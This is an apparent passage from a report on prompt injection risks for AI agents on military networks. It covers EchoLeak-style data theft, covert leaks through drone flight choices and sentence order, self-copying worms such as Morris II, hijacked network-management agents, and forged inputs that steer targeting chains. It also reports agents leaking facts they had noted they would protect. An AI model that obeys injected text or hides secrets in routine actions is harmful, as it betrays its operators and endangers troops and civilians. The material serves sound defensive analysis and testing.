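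The last assumption is that people can undo an agent's mistakes, which is doubtful even in civilian use. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, note that nobody can take back an email an agent has sent or a payment it has made, although a bank may refund the money. In military use, whether people can undo a mistake depends on what the agent has the authority to do. A unit that sends a drone to the wrong valley can recall it and lose only time, but it can't recall a shell it has fired or a secret that has reached the enemy.

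### What the army has in its favour

Secrecy is the best reason to think these published rates overstate the danger. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that attackers usually have to refine an injection repeatedly, using the target's responses, before it succeeds. Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't know the system they face and risk discovery each time they try.

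An enemy can still practise on the public version of the model. Anthropic's coding test resembles that situation, since the attacking program practised on older models before attacking Opus 5. Only 0.56% of its attempts succeeded, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. However, it had practised on the same scenarios, whereas an enemy would have to guess what the officer asks for and which tools the agent has. Nobody has published how much this would lower an enemy's success rate, which is probably the most important missing figure.

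An army that chooses an open-weight model gives up much of this advantage. Such models are attractive for a closed network because they run without a connection to their developer, but the enemy can download the same files. Secrecy about the rest of the system may not last either, because an enemy who captures a laptop could obtain the standing instructions, the filters and a working copy to practise on. Computer-security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883.

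Vetting users protects only against direct injection by a user, which OpenAI's figures suggest is already the much rarer type of failure. It does not stop an adversary from planting instructions in captured papers that the agent reads.

Giving the agent a narrower task helps more. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a screen. In the AutoDojo tests, attacks also succeeded much more often on tasks that left the choice of action to the agent. The officer would therefore reduce the risk by asking only for a summary, or for the grid references on a particular map, but she would lose some of the benefit of having an agent, which was supposed to notice things she had not thought to ask about.

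A perfect score on a narrow task may not last. In Anthropic's July card, the later Opus 4.8 failed in 17.44% of coding attempts without extended reasoning, compared with zero in the February result. The tests were probably not identical, and the attacker may have improved more than the model declined, but in either case the February result was a poor predictor of the July one.

### Testing the system that soldiers use

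An army could measure the value of secrecy by comparing how well two teams attack the same system. The test should use the fielded system, with the same model version, standing instructions, tools and filters, reading real captured documents. One team would get a full copy and months to practise on it. The other would get only what an enemy has, which is the public models, any open-weight files and whatever it can guess. Safety rankings of models are a poor substitute for this test. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four safety tests and found no agreement in how the tests ranked them, although the tests covered different kinds of risk.

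Both teams should try to make the agent take actions that look routine, such as flying a drone to the wrong place, as well as commit obvious crimes. They should write some of their text to take effect days later through the agent's memory, since Chu found no benchmark that covers attacks across separate sessions. The testers should also run genuine enemy documents with nothing planted in them, to count how many the filters withhold.

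Testers need to design the scoring as carefully as the attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring program that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, even for something else. It reported a success rate of 21.7%, when the true rate was 1.2%. Because of another fault, 91% of the planted texts were removed before the agent saw them but still counted as attempts, which would make a vulnerable agent look secure. Testers should confirm that the model received the text and check the details of what it did, including any grid reference it used. They should also report results for each task, because an average can hide a failure on one of them.

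If the team with the full copy can't hijack the agent after thousands of varied attempts, the army has good reason to trust the defences for those tasks, at least until attackers improve. If only that team succeeds, the agent is safe as long as the enemy doesn't know what that team knows, and commanders should plan for the enemy capturing a copy. If the team without the full copy also succeeds, secrecy isn't protecting the agent, and the army should remove its authority to take the actions that team triggered, unless a safeguard outside the model can block them.

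## What a hijacked agent could do inside a classified network

Once an injected instruction gets past the model and its filters, the harm depends on what the agent can read, what it can change and who sees the results. Armed forces keep their most valuable information on networks with no link to the internet, but a hijacked agent there could still leak secrets through the reports, orders and drone flights the network produces. An enemy can learn a good deal from a small change in one of them.

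### The three conditions for a leak

An enemy can use an injected instruction to make an agent leak a secret only if the agent has access to the secret, reads hostile material, and can write or do something that the enemy can observe. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of leak, even if the model obeys every injected instruction.

An agent that processes captured papers meets the second condition because reading them is its job. The Pentagon is now extending the first condition. Its CDAO has cleared agents from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for work at the secret level, according to UNIAN's *Пентагон вперше допустив агентів ШІ до роботи з документами під грифом "секретно"*, a Ukrainian report based on Defence Express. The agents' tasks are not public. The Defense Intelligence Agency has also put a language model called ChatDIA on JWICS, a top-secret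 network, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (2026), though a model that only answers questions is not an agent. The remaining condition, a path out, is the most in doubt.

### EchoLeak

The best-studied civilian example, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), had all three. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions from the company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*.

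The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing the hostile material from outside the company, and needed no account there. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email along with other material. Copilot could read any email or file the employee could, so the attack could expose any of them.

Copilot could not send emails, so the injected instruction made it include an image in its answer, with the secret written into the image's web address. Programs that display such answers fetch images automatically. The request for this image sent the secret to the attacker's server, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

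The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards. A detector missed the email because it was worded like a request to a human colleague. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in a less common format. The display program loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from anywhere on request. This last failure is the most relevant to an army because its closed networks also depend on a short list of trusted routes.

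Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and knew of no attack on a customer. According to Reddy and Gujral, it has since begun stripping such links and images from outside content, and it reportedly added options to limit Copilot's external communications. These measures limit how data can leave the network, so they help even if the model still follows instructions in a hostile email.

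The only known attackers to use EchoLeak were researchers, so Reddy and Gujral overstate slightly when they call it the first known case of an attacker "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from a product in use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of the same type in the same product, from February 2024. A hostile email made Copilot collect material from the inbox and hide it in a link, but the user had to click the link, which EchoLeak did not require. EchoLeak's severity is also debatable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

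The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Stolen data would have left from the servers that ran the agent, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

### A disputed case from 2026

The nearest military case, the Accenture contractor's alleged use of a personal coding agent on a Pentagon system, is much less certain. All three conditions may have been present. The system served several intelligence agencies and held controlled unclassified information, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026). The agent needed an internet connection to work, and it reportedly sent passwords to a flawed website that could have exposed it to injected instructions. But no attack is known, and WIRED relied on unnamed sources. Accenture denies the allegations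 and did not tell WIRED who had investigated them.

The system was on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and WIRED reported no indication that hackers had got into a classified one. However, developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to the secret and top-secret networks. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told WIRED that code could behave normally on NIPRNet but do something malicious on a secret network. A hijacked coding agent could therefore harm a classified network without running on it, by writing software that someone later moves there.

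No leak from a military network through prompt injection appears to have been publicly documented. This is only weak evidence of safety, because an army would probably classify such an incident and might not notice one in which no file left the network.

### Ways out of a closed network

A closed network exists to inform people outside it, and each channel it uses to do so is a possible route for data to leak. The routes below are projections, because the published demonstrations all involve civilian products.

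If a staff officer asks for a version of an assessment that can be shared with allies, a hijacked agent could include a fact that should have been withheld. The fact would then be on an ally's network, where the enemy would still need a spy or a break-in to get it. A cross-domain solution, the controlled gateway between networks of different classification, may stop the report if it contains a forbidden word or a secret marking. It has much less to detect if every sentence is harmless and the message is encoded in the order of the sentences. Lists can carry information the same way. For example, five towns can be listed in 120 different orders, enough to carry almost seven bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question).

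Unclassified summaries are more useful to the enemy than reports for allies, because he can often read them without stealing anything. Warnings to shipping and statements to the press, for example, are public. A hijacked agent that schedules radio reports could also signal through their timing, because a listener can record when a station transmits and for how long without breaking the encryption.

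Requests for information leave a closed network too. In November 2026, news emerged of a breach of an unclassified system that CIA analysts use to study public sources. No one has said that the breach involved prompt injection, and the documents in the system were not secret. But experts cited in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) said the analysts' searches could show which governments and military developments they were watching. If an agent on a classified network can request searches on an outside system, an enemy who has broken into that system can learn something from each request.

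The US Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents are supposed to work in air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside ones, and to hide any outside transmissions they need to make, Help Net Security reports. This suggests the Army thinks a missing internet link does not necessarily stop an agent from operating or communicating with the outside.

### Three bits

The most exposed path for leaking secrets is behaviour the enemy can watch directly, such as a drone flight. Such behaviour can carry very little information, but some military secrets are short enough to leak this way.

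Suppose the enemy wants to cross a river at one of eight places and knows that a hidden missile battery defends one of them. If the eight are equally likely, the number of bits he needs is

log₂ 8 = 3

He can number the crossings from 0 to 7 and write each number as three binary digits, so that crossing 5 is 101. He can then read the three digits from a single flight by noting whether the drone leaves in the morning or the afternoon, turns north or south, and comes home along the river or the road. None of these choices would look odd to the officer. Even one digit helps, because it reduces the eight possible crossings to four.

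Observation is unreliable, and weather or a busy crew may change a flight. If the enemy reads each digit wrongly 10% of the time, he gets all three right with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, compared with 12.5% for a guess. If the agent repeats the message over three flights and he takes the majority for each digit, the error per digit falls to 2.8% and his chance of getting all three right rises to about 92%.

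At three bits a day, a one-megabyte file, which holds 8 million bits, would take over 7,000 years to send by this path. Even the short message can get through only if the agent has read where the battery is and controls those details of the flight. The enemy must also be able to tell a signal from an ordinary flight, since drones fly every day. His code has to be in a document that the unit holds, and an officer who finds it learns which crossings interest the enemy and could send a flight that points him to the wrong one.

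### Finishing the mission and leaking anyway

The flight in that example could still photograph everything the officer asked for. Burak Oktenli makes the general claim in the title of his November 2026 article, *The Pentagon's A.I. agents could complete mission and still leak secrets*. He is an independent researcher who specialises in authority over military AI, according to The Cove's *Burak Oktenli*. If his claim is right, an army can't tell whether an agent is safe by checking that it did its job. Two civilian findings support him, although neither involves a military system.

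*AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. The agents learned a private fact and then opened a page where their choices could reveal it. In 1,383 of 7,630 sessions, an agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned. It leaked the fact anyway in 784 of those sessions, or 56.7%. Claude, for example, noted that it was moving to a new site without sharing the user's subscription plan, and then opened the help guide for that plan. In other sessions, agents protected the fact by choosing general help.

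An agent that routes drones could also leak a secret through their flight paths, without any enemy instruction. If the agent has read where a missile battery is and routes every flight around the site to keep it secret, the gap in the flights shows the enemy where to look. Reviewers who read the agent's notes would not find the problem, because the agent would have written that it was protecting the battery.

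In the second case, an engineer told a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions pointed it to a file for one access token, but the file also held live passwords. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service, according to TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company whose own product detected the incident. An army that runs the model inside its closed network would avoid this leak, although the passwords might still end up in logs that more people can read.

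### Combining facts from separate compartments

Intelligence agencies limit the damage from a spy or a careless analyst by dividing secrets into compartments and letting each person see only what they need. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI company, told Fortune (2026) that if every analyst's assistant has all of an agency's secrets, compartmentalisation "goes out the window". An analyst who works on Iraq, he said, should not be reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology.

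The eight crossings also illustrate the risk that an agent will combine protected records into a new secret. Suppose no document gives the battery's location. A supply record shows extra generator fuel going to a transport company, a personnel record shows missile technicians joining the same company, and a road plan puts that company at crossing 5. Each clerk sees only one of these records, so none can locate the battery. An agent that reads all three can, the answer is still only three bits long, and a later search for stolen documents would find nothing missing.

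The risk depends on whose permissions the agent uses. Copilot could read only what the employee using it could read, so EchoLeak gave an attacker one person's access. An army could impose the same rule, and a supply clerk's hijacked agent might then see only fuel records. But an agent that scans many systems for a commander, as Agent Network is supposed to, is useful largely because it can combine their data. If an agent's memory is shared between users, facts it read for one may also appear in its work for another. An injected instruction that spread to other agents would widen the attacker's access further.

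### Agents that run the network

Some agents will maintain and defend the network, and an enemy who hijacks one may be able to do harm without stealing anything. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily injected instructions could make such an agent do something dangerous. An operator gave the agent a normal task, such as finding out why a service was slow, along with a ticket, log or chat message that might contain hostile text. The agent then chose one of six simulated tools. Four were fairly harmless, such as one that fetched logs. Another returned a map of the network, and the last changed the network's configuration.

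Of the 130 scenarios, 40 contained no attack, 40 contained a crude attack, such as an order to ignore policy, and 40 contained a more plausible attack, such as a false claim that a manager had approved an urgent change. In the remaining ten, a change really had been approved and the agent was supposed to make it. The researchers used three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows how often the attacks led to an unsafe action for the three models combined.

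| Defence | Crude attacks | Plausible attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Instructions repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Spotlighting | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Second check by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Configuration tool blocked | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Approval record checked by code | 0% | 0% | 0% |

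The models behind these averages differed widely. With spotlighting, Llama took an unsafe action in 1.25% of attacks and Qwen in 48.75%. Blocking the configuration tool worked fairly well against attacks, but it also prevented every approved change. The 5% of attacks that still led to an unsafe action presumably involved the network map, which is sensitive even though reading it changes nothing.

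The last defence checks each proposed change against a separate system's record of the approved device, change and time. An attacker can write text that falsely claims an approval, but this doesn't add one to the record. The method stopped all 240 attacks and allowed every approved change. The perfect score partly reflects Shayoni and colleagues' assumption that the attacker cannot alter the record. An enemy who had broken into the approval system could make a hostile change look legitimate.

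The high failure rates are weak evidence about the models on GenAI.mil, which are much larger and newer than the three tested. The test could also understate the risk, because it used a fixed set of attacks and stopped after one action. A real enemy could revise the text of an attack, and an agent that safely fetched a log might then encounter the hostile instruction inside it.

On a military network, an unsafe configuration change could cut a headquarters off from a brigade just before an attack. It could also weaken the separation between two parts of the network, which might let data leak out. A configuration change can't create a missing physical connection, but a closed network may have gateways to other networks and laptops with radios. Some of the scenarios involved the agent dismissing a security alert, which on a real network would give an intruder more time. The enemy may be able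 to plant the text from outside the network, because a login page that records failed attempts can save whatever username an outsider enters to the log.

The US Army has not yet decided how much of this authority to give its agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that it had "mapped out" a cyber protection team of agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. The agents trained in an isolated environment and have since worked inside the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, where people check their work. Eubank wants to loosen the restrictions on them step by step, and said that none had strayed so far. That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it is weak evidence that they can resist hijacking unless someone has tried to hijack them.

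Another programme, Project Griffin, is looking for agents that respond to attacks so that a person doesn't have to do so immediately. An enemy could exploit even a response that seems relatively safe, such as disconnecting an infected computer. If they can't break into a command post's computers, they might still get an agent to disconnect them by planting a false report that they are infected.

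## Whether one hijacked agent can infect others

So far, an injected instruction has affected only the agent that read the enemy's material. It could do far more harm if it included a command to copy the injected text into messages, shared files or a common memory that other agents read. Each agent that obeyed would pass the text on, possibly to agents that never handle enemy documents. Researchers call such text a worm, after programs that copy themselves between computers.

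Suppose the captured papers contain an instruction to repeat that instruction in every summary. The agent does so, and the officer files the summary in an intelligence database. A day later, an analyst in a neighbouring brigade asks her agent about the valley. Her agent finds the summary and obeys the instruction, so her report contains it too.

An agent can pass on an injected instruction even without obeying it. Intelligence reports often quote captured documents word for word, so an agent that spots the instruction and quotes it in a warning still exposes the next agent to it.

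### Three experiments from 2024

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm called Morris II and tested it on email assistants they had made, mostly running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. To draft an email, these assistants search the user's mailbox for related messages and add them to the text the model reads. The worm was an email containing instructions for the model to ignore its other instructions, copy the email's whole text into the draft, and add private details from the other messages. When the user sent the draft, the worm entered the recipient's mailbox, where a later search could retrieve it.

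The mailboxes held 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed American energy company. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails for each draft, about one in five of the replies it wrote and the drafts it expanded carried both the worm and some private data. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote from a subject line alone, because the search found the worm less often.

The worm's opening words strongly affected how often the search found it. In a test where the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, a worm that began with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron turned up 77.1% of the time, compared with 19.5% for one that began with general greetings. An enemy would presumably begin the worm with the names of places and units that intelligence staff search for.

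Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm through 20 mailboxes in a row, placing it directly among the retrieved emails. It copied itself and stole data more than 90% of the time until the 11th step, and between 40% and 80% of the time by the 20th. The rate at the 20th step was still close to 100% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 64% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers counted every draft as sent, although a real user might notice a block of strange instructions in it. The stolen data went to other users rather than the attacker, because the worm couldn't control who received the emails.

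*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents that work together for one user. The first agent in a chain read an email, PDF or web page containing a planted instruction, and the others refined its output. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, an instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. A self-copying instruction did get past it, but succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw the full history. GPT-4o spread the instruction more reliably than the older GPT-3.5, which more often garbled the text or did nothing.

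Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs and remembered their conversations. One agent started with an injected instruction, which reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after about five turns and all 50 in the largest after about eleven. The instruction spread this well only because it included a command for the model that rated each memory's importance to give it the highest score. Without that command, GPT-4o rated the instruction 1.94 out of 10 on average, the agents stopped recalling it, and it died out after three turns.

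*Agent Smith*, by Gu, Zheng and colleagues, claims in its subtitle that a single image can jailbreak one million agents "exponentially fast". The million agents were simulated. Lee and Tiwari point out that the attack depends on altered images and on agents that retrieve pictures, and that it contains no self-copying text. Images tuned to one model work poorly on others, so an attack of this kind would probably need a fleet whose agents all run the same model.

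### Worms since 2024

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has developed into a way of delivering malicious software, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. The instruction enters the text the model reads.
2. It overcomes the model's refusals.
3. It uses the model to find out what the agent can reach.
4. It lasts beyond a single session.
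5. It fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. It spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. It does the intended harm.

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 studies and incidents examined, from February 2023 to January 2026, included more than five. Attacks spread in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 on.

This increase is weaker evidence about worms than it seems, because Brodt and colleagues count an attack as spreading if one application triggers another on the same device. By the labels in their table, four of the 11 spreading cases only abused an agent's permissions, and about four involved text that copied itself to other agents or users. They also picked prominent cases, so the counts partly reflect what researchers chose to study. Their total for attacks with four or more stages also varies, from at least 15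 in the introduction to at least 21 in the abstract and 22 in the table.

The study classes Morris II, Prompt Infection and AgentHopper as worms, and all three are researchers' demonstrations. AgentHopper, which dates from 2025, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise describes Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as a worm that anyone has seen spreading through public email.

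Other recent work concerns commercial products. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that a hostile email could make Google's Gemini assistant leak the subject line of another message, and described a worm that attackers could build on the same flaw. *AgentWorm* (2026) claims to have demonstrated an instruction that took lasting control of agents and spread over several steps in a production-scale ecosystem. The attack exploited agents that read from many channels, can run any command, and load settings files with the same force as the developer's standing instructions. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) claims that worms spread through saved files between agents built on different software frameworks, without human action. Unlike Morris II, an instruction in a file that an agent loads automatically doesn't need a search to retrieve it.

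*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different danger, a program that uses a language model to break into computers. It spreads by hacking machines, so it could still spread even if models ignored every injected instruction.

Attacks that spread slowly through shared memory have received much less attention. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent system they examined and how quickly the threat took effect. Some papers fit several categories, so there were 144 entries in total. Only nine of these covered threats that build up across sessions or lie dormant, and that affect groups of agents, their suppliers or their governance.

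### When the spread grows

Suppose each hijacked agent puts the text in front of *c* others, and each of those obeys it and passes it on with probability *p*. On average, one hijacked agent then produces

*R* = *c* · *p*

more. The expected number in the *n*th generation is *R*^*n*, so the spread grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The table uses *c* = 8.

| *p* | *R* | Expected hijacked agents in the fifth generation |
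|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,024 |

A modest change in *p* can therefore turn a local infection into a widespread one. If the eight recipients respond independently, a spread with *R* = 1.6 still dies out by chance about 30% of the time, because the first few agents may all ignore the text. An enemy who starts it in three separate places reduces the chance that all three die out to under 3%.

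The model leaves out the fact that a real infection slows as it spreads, because a fleet has a limited number of agents and hijacked ones increasingly send the text to others that already have it. *c* counts everyone an agent reaches before someone cleans it up, so wiping its memory every night would lower *c*. If one draft in five carries the Morris II worm, an assistant that writes to 20 different people before anyone intervenes will infect four of their assistants on average, provided they use similar ones.

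The published figures for *p* are rough. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Instructions in messages between the agents made one of them exceed its role in 31% of attempts. That would give an *R* of about 2.5 with eight recipients, but the test didn't require the agent to pass the instruction on. The paper also used models from 2024 and reported the result for the worst-performing model on each type of attack.

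In a fleet of agents that all run the same newer model, an injected instruction that is spreading would probably succeed much more often than the model's average rate in tests. Anthropic measured a 0.2% success rate for Claude Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test, and at that rate each hijacked agent would need to reach more than 500 others for the spread to grow. But that rate is an average over many attacks, most of which fail. A text that is spreading has already hijacked at least one agent, and an attack that has worked on a model once will often work on it again. The instruction might still fail when it arrives in another agent's message during a different task.

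If every agent in a fleet runs the same model, *p* is similar everywhere, and no group of more resistant agents interrupts the spread. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and half of the eight recipients switch to a model that always ignores the injected text. The average *p* falls to 0.1 and *R* falls from 1.6 to 0.8, so the spread dies out. Real models differ less sharply, and an attack that beats a resistant model often works on weaker ones too. A mixture of models therefore protects best against an enemy who developed the attack on a weak model.

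An army could measure *p* safely by planting a sentence that asks agents to repeat a harmless code word, then counting the copies.

### Free text and fixed formats in a combat cloud

A combat cloud is a shared data network that joins aircraft, drones and command posts, so that a drone's sighting can reach a pilot or a gun crew within seconds. Much of its traffic consists of fixed-format messages. On Link 16, a data link that NATO aircraft use, a report on another aircraft has set fields for information such as position, speed and identity. The receiving computer always interprets the number in the altitude field as an altitude. An injected instruction can't copy itself through these messages because a sentence doesn't fit in such a field, so *p* is zero.

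Free text travels alongside these messages. Staff officers use chat, write intelligence summaries and explain a commander's intentions in ordinary sentences, because message formats have no field for information such as a patrol's suspicion that a diary is forged. Even Link 16 has a free-text message. The risk of infection therefore depends on whether an agent reads the text in a given field, not on how modern or secure the network is.

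This makes worms more likely in command posts than in aircraft. Agent Network's agents are supposed to scan intelligence and operational systems, which may come to hold a lot of text written by other agents. A drone that accepts only coordinates can't receive the text that would carry a worm.

Fixed message formats can still carry false content. A hijacked agent could report an empty field as an artillery position, and every unit on the network would see it at once. The receiving agents would be misled but not hijacked. They would not start inventing positions of their own, so correcting the source would usually be enough.

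A hijacked agent can also direct the drones under its authority without infecting them, by sending each one a valid order in the correct format. Paul and Nandy found that the coordinating agent, which assigns tasks to the others, was a target in eight of their 14 types of attack. Attacks that misused its coordinating role succeeded 28% of the time.

### What might stop it

Fixed formats are the best reason to doubt that a worm could spread through a combat cloud, and armies could extend them to messages between agents. Low bandwidth is a weaker obstacle. A 300-word instruction, the length of the one Bargury hid in a document, is about 14,400 bits, so a slow radio link of 2,400 bits per second can send it in six seconds. A slow link may still hinder a worm indirectly, because it forces units to keep their reports short. An agent that condenses a page into two lines may drop the instruction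 or garble it.

Military networks also check who sent a message, but a hijacked agent is still a legitimate member of the network with a valid key. Paul and Nandy report that signing messages and recording where their contents came from cut attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Most of that improvement probably came from blocking forged messages, since a hijacked agent can still sign its own.

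A worm may be detectable because it copies itself, so the same unusual passage appears in what an agent reads and what it writes. A detector that Cohen and colleagues designed for Morris II caught every worm in their tests and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless messages. An intelligence unit would probably get many more false alarms, because its reports are supposed to repeat passages from captured documents.

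Differences between national systems should slow a worm considerably. Allies may use different models, and an officer often has to approve information before it goes to another country. But translating a message would not remove a plainly worded instruction from it, and several allies could easily end up buying from the same few AI companies.

A proposal from South Korea would make allied models more alike. In *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) consider allies that train a language model together through federated learning. Each country trains a copy on its own secret data and shares only the resulting weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The allies combine these into a common model and repeat the process. The researchers, some of whom work at a South Korean defence institute,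 warn that a hostile or compromised member could extract secrets from the model, benefit without contributing data, introduce errors into the model's reasoning, or spread false information. They suggest that AI models attack and defend the system in war games supervised by experts, and that experts and models draft security rules together.

The paper is a perspective paper and reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence of how often such attacks would work. It also doesn't show that any alliance trains a model this way, although it says the US Defense Department is exploring the method with allies. Some of its examples aren't prompt injection in the usual sense. A member that tampers with training data or weights is poisoning the model, and one that holds back its data is only cheating its partners. The paper also doesn't examine agents that send each other messages.

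If the process Lee and colleagues propose worked as described, every member would end up running nearly the same model. A text that hijacked one country's agents would then probably work on the others', so a worm could spread further between allies.

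## Friendly fire, civilian harm and escalation

The drone in the example is unarmed, so a hijacked agent has so far only wasted a flight or leaked a short secret. If the same box of papers fed a system that proposes targets, a planted line could lead to an artillery strike. Nobody has documented such a case. The evidence comes from civilian experiments and from wartime accidents in which people died because of bad information that no enemy had planted.

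### What an adversary would want

*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), by a researcher in international law, lists aims an enemy might have. It covers adversarial examples and data poisoning, not prompt injection, but an enemy could have the same aims with any of these methods. The table applies these aims to the captured papers.

| Kwik's term | What the adversary wants | Example |
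|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Fire on the deployer's own forces | A friendly bridge crossing becomes an enemy battery |
| Civilian false positive | Fire on civilians | A school becomes a headquarters |
| Agnostic false positive | Fire wasted on anything else | The guns shell an empty valley |
| False negative | Real targets missed | The summary leaves out a real battery |
| Random drop | More errors of any kind | Grid references come out scrambled |

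Kwik argues that the second aim can serve a military purpose, because a weaker side can use civilian deaths to split alliances or turn local people against an occupier. The effect may be greater, Kwik adds, when the occupier's own weapons kill the civilians. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a shorter piece by Kwik, gives a fictional example. A market vendor hands out turtle figurines, and an occupying army's automated guns classify them as rifles and shoot dozens of villagers. The army then withdraws every gun of that type. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a real turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty.

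Kwik considers random drop the easiest aim because any error counts as a success. It is also enough for an adversary who only wants the deployer to lose trust in the system and withdraw it. Wasted fire is harder to cause, and fire on a chosen kind of target is harder still, because the classifier has to give one particular wrong answer. Some false negatives are just as hard to cause. Soldiers hiding from a camera need any label except "soldier", but an adversary who wants the system to hold its fire must make it detect civilians who aren't there. The adversary usually can't see which label the system has given, only whether it shoots.

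The differences in difficulty are probably smaller for an agent that reads language. An attacker has to find a pattern that makes an image classifier output the label "tank", but he can tell an agent what he wants in words. A sentence that names a friendly bridge is no harder to write than one that names an empty field. He still has to know when the deployer's troops will be at the bridge, and the target has to pass any check against a map of friendly positions. An empty field would pass that check, so wasted fire should remain easier to cause than friendly fire.

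The model's refusals may not help much. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that about half of commercial models identified military targets when first asked, and almost all did when told it was for a game (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*). A model might refuse an explicit request to shell a school, but it probably wouldn't refuse if a page it reads calls the school a headquarters.

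### From a captured page to a shot

Suppose a captured page gives the location of an artillery battery. One agent extracts the location, a second nominates it as a target, a third matches a weapon to it, and an officer approves the strike. This hypothetical chain resembles the Maven Smart System as described in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In that account, language models such as Claude summarise documents, the software suggests targets and helps staff rank them and choose munitions, and people review the results.

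The first agent reads the page and fills in a record with a grid reference, a type of target and a date. An injected instruction could make it enter a different grid reference, omit the battery, or add that drone footage had confirmed it. A forger needs no instruction, because he can write the wrong location on the page and let the agent copy it. The change can be as small as one digit. An eight-digit military grid reference uses four digits for the distance east and four for the distance north, and is precise to 10 metres. Raising one digit by one moves the point by 10 metres, 100 metres, 1 kilometre or 10 kilometres, depending on the digit. Ordinary code can check that the grid reference in the record appears on the page. This would expose an altered digit, but not a false location that the enemy wrote on the page.

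The second agent compares the record with other intelligence and decides whether to propose a strike, and how urgently. If it receives only the grid reference, type and date, the injected text can't reach it, but it still relies on whatever the first agent entered. If it also reads the page, the instruction could make it put the battery at the top of the list or ignore a report of a clinic next door. A forger could create some of the same urgency without an injected instruction, by writing that the battery will move at dawn.

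Code can compare a nominated target with a no-strike list and with friendly positions. The army can also require a second source, but that rule fails if the second source derives from the first. For example, the first agent's summary might enter a database and return a day later as a separate report. If the second source is a satellite photograph, a decoy gun at the reported location would also satisfy the rule.

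An injected instruction that reached the third agent could call for a larger bomb, or delay the strike until a friendly column was passing. False content can have a similar effect. If a forged diary describes the battery as buried under concrete, the agent could reasonably choose a heavy bomb. Conventional software can estimate the blast and the number of people nearby from its own data, and can confirm that the grid reference hasn't changed since the first record, but neither check will reveal that the location was wrong from the start.

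The officer still decides, but the agents influence what she sees. A hijacked agent could attach an old photograph or leave out another analyst's doubts. The Lieber Institute article notes that a manipulated model of this kind does harm only through the person it advises, which makes legal responsibility harder to determine. The officer's best protection is evidence that no agent selected, such as a photograph she requested herself that morning.

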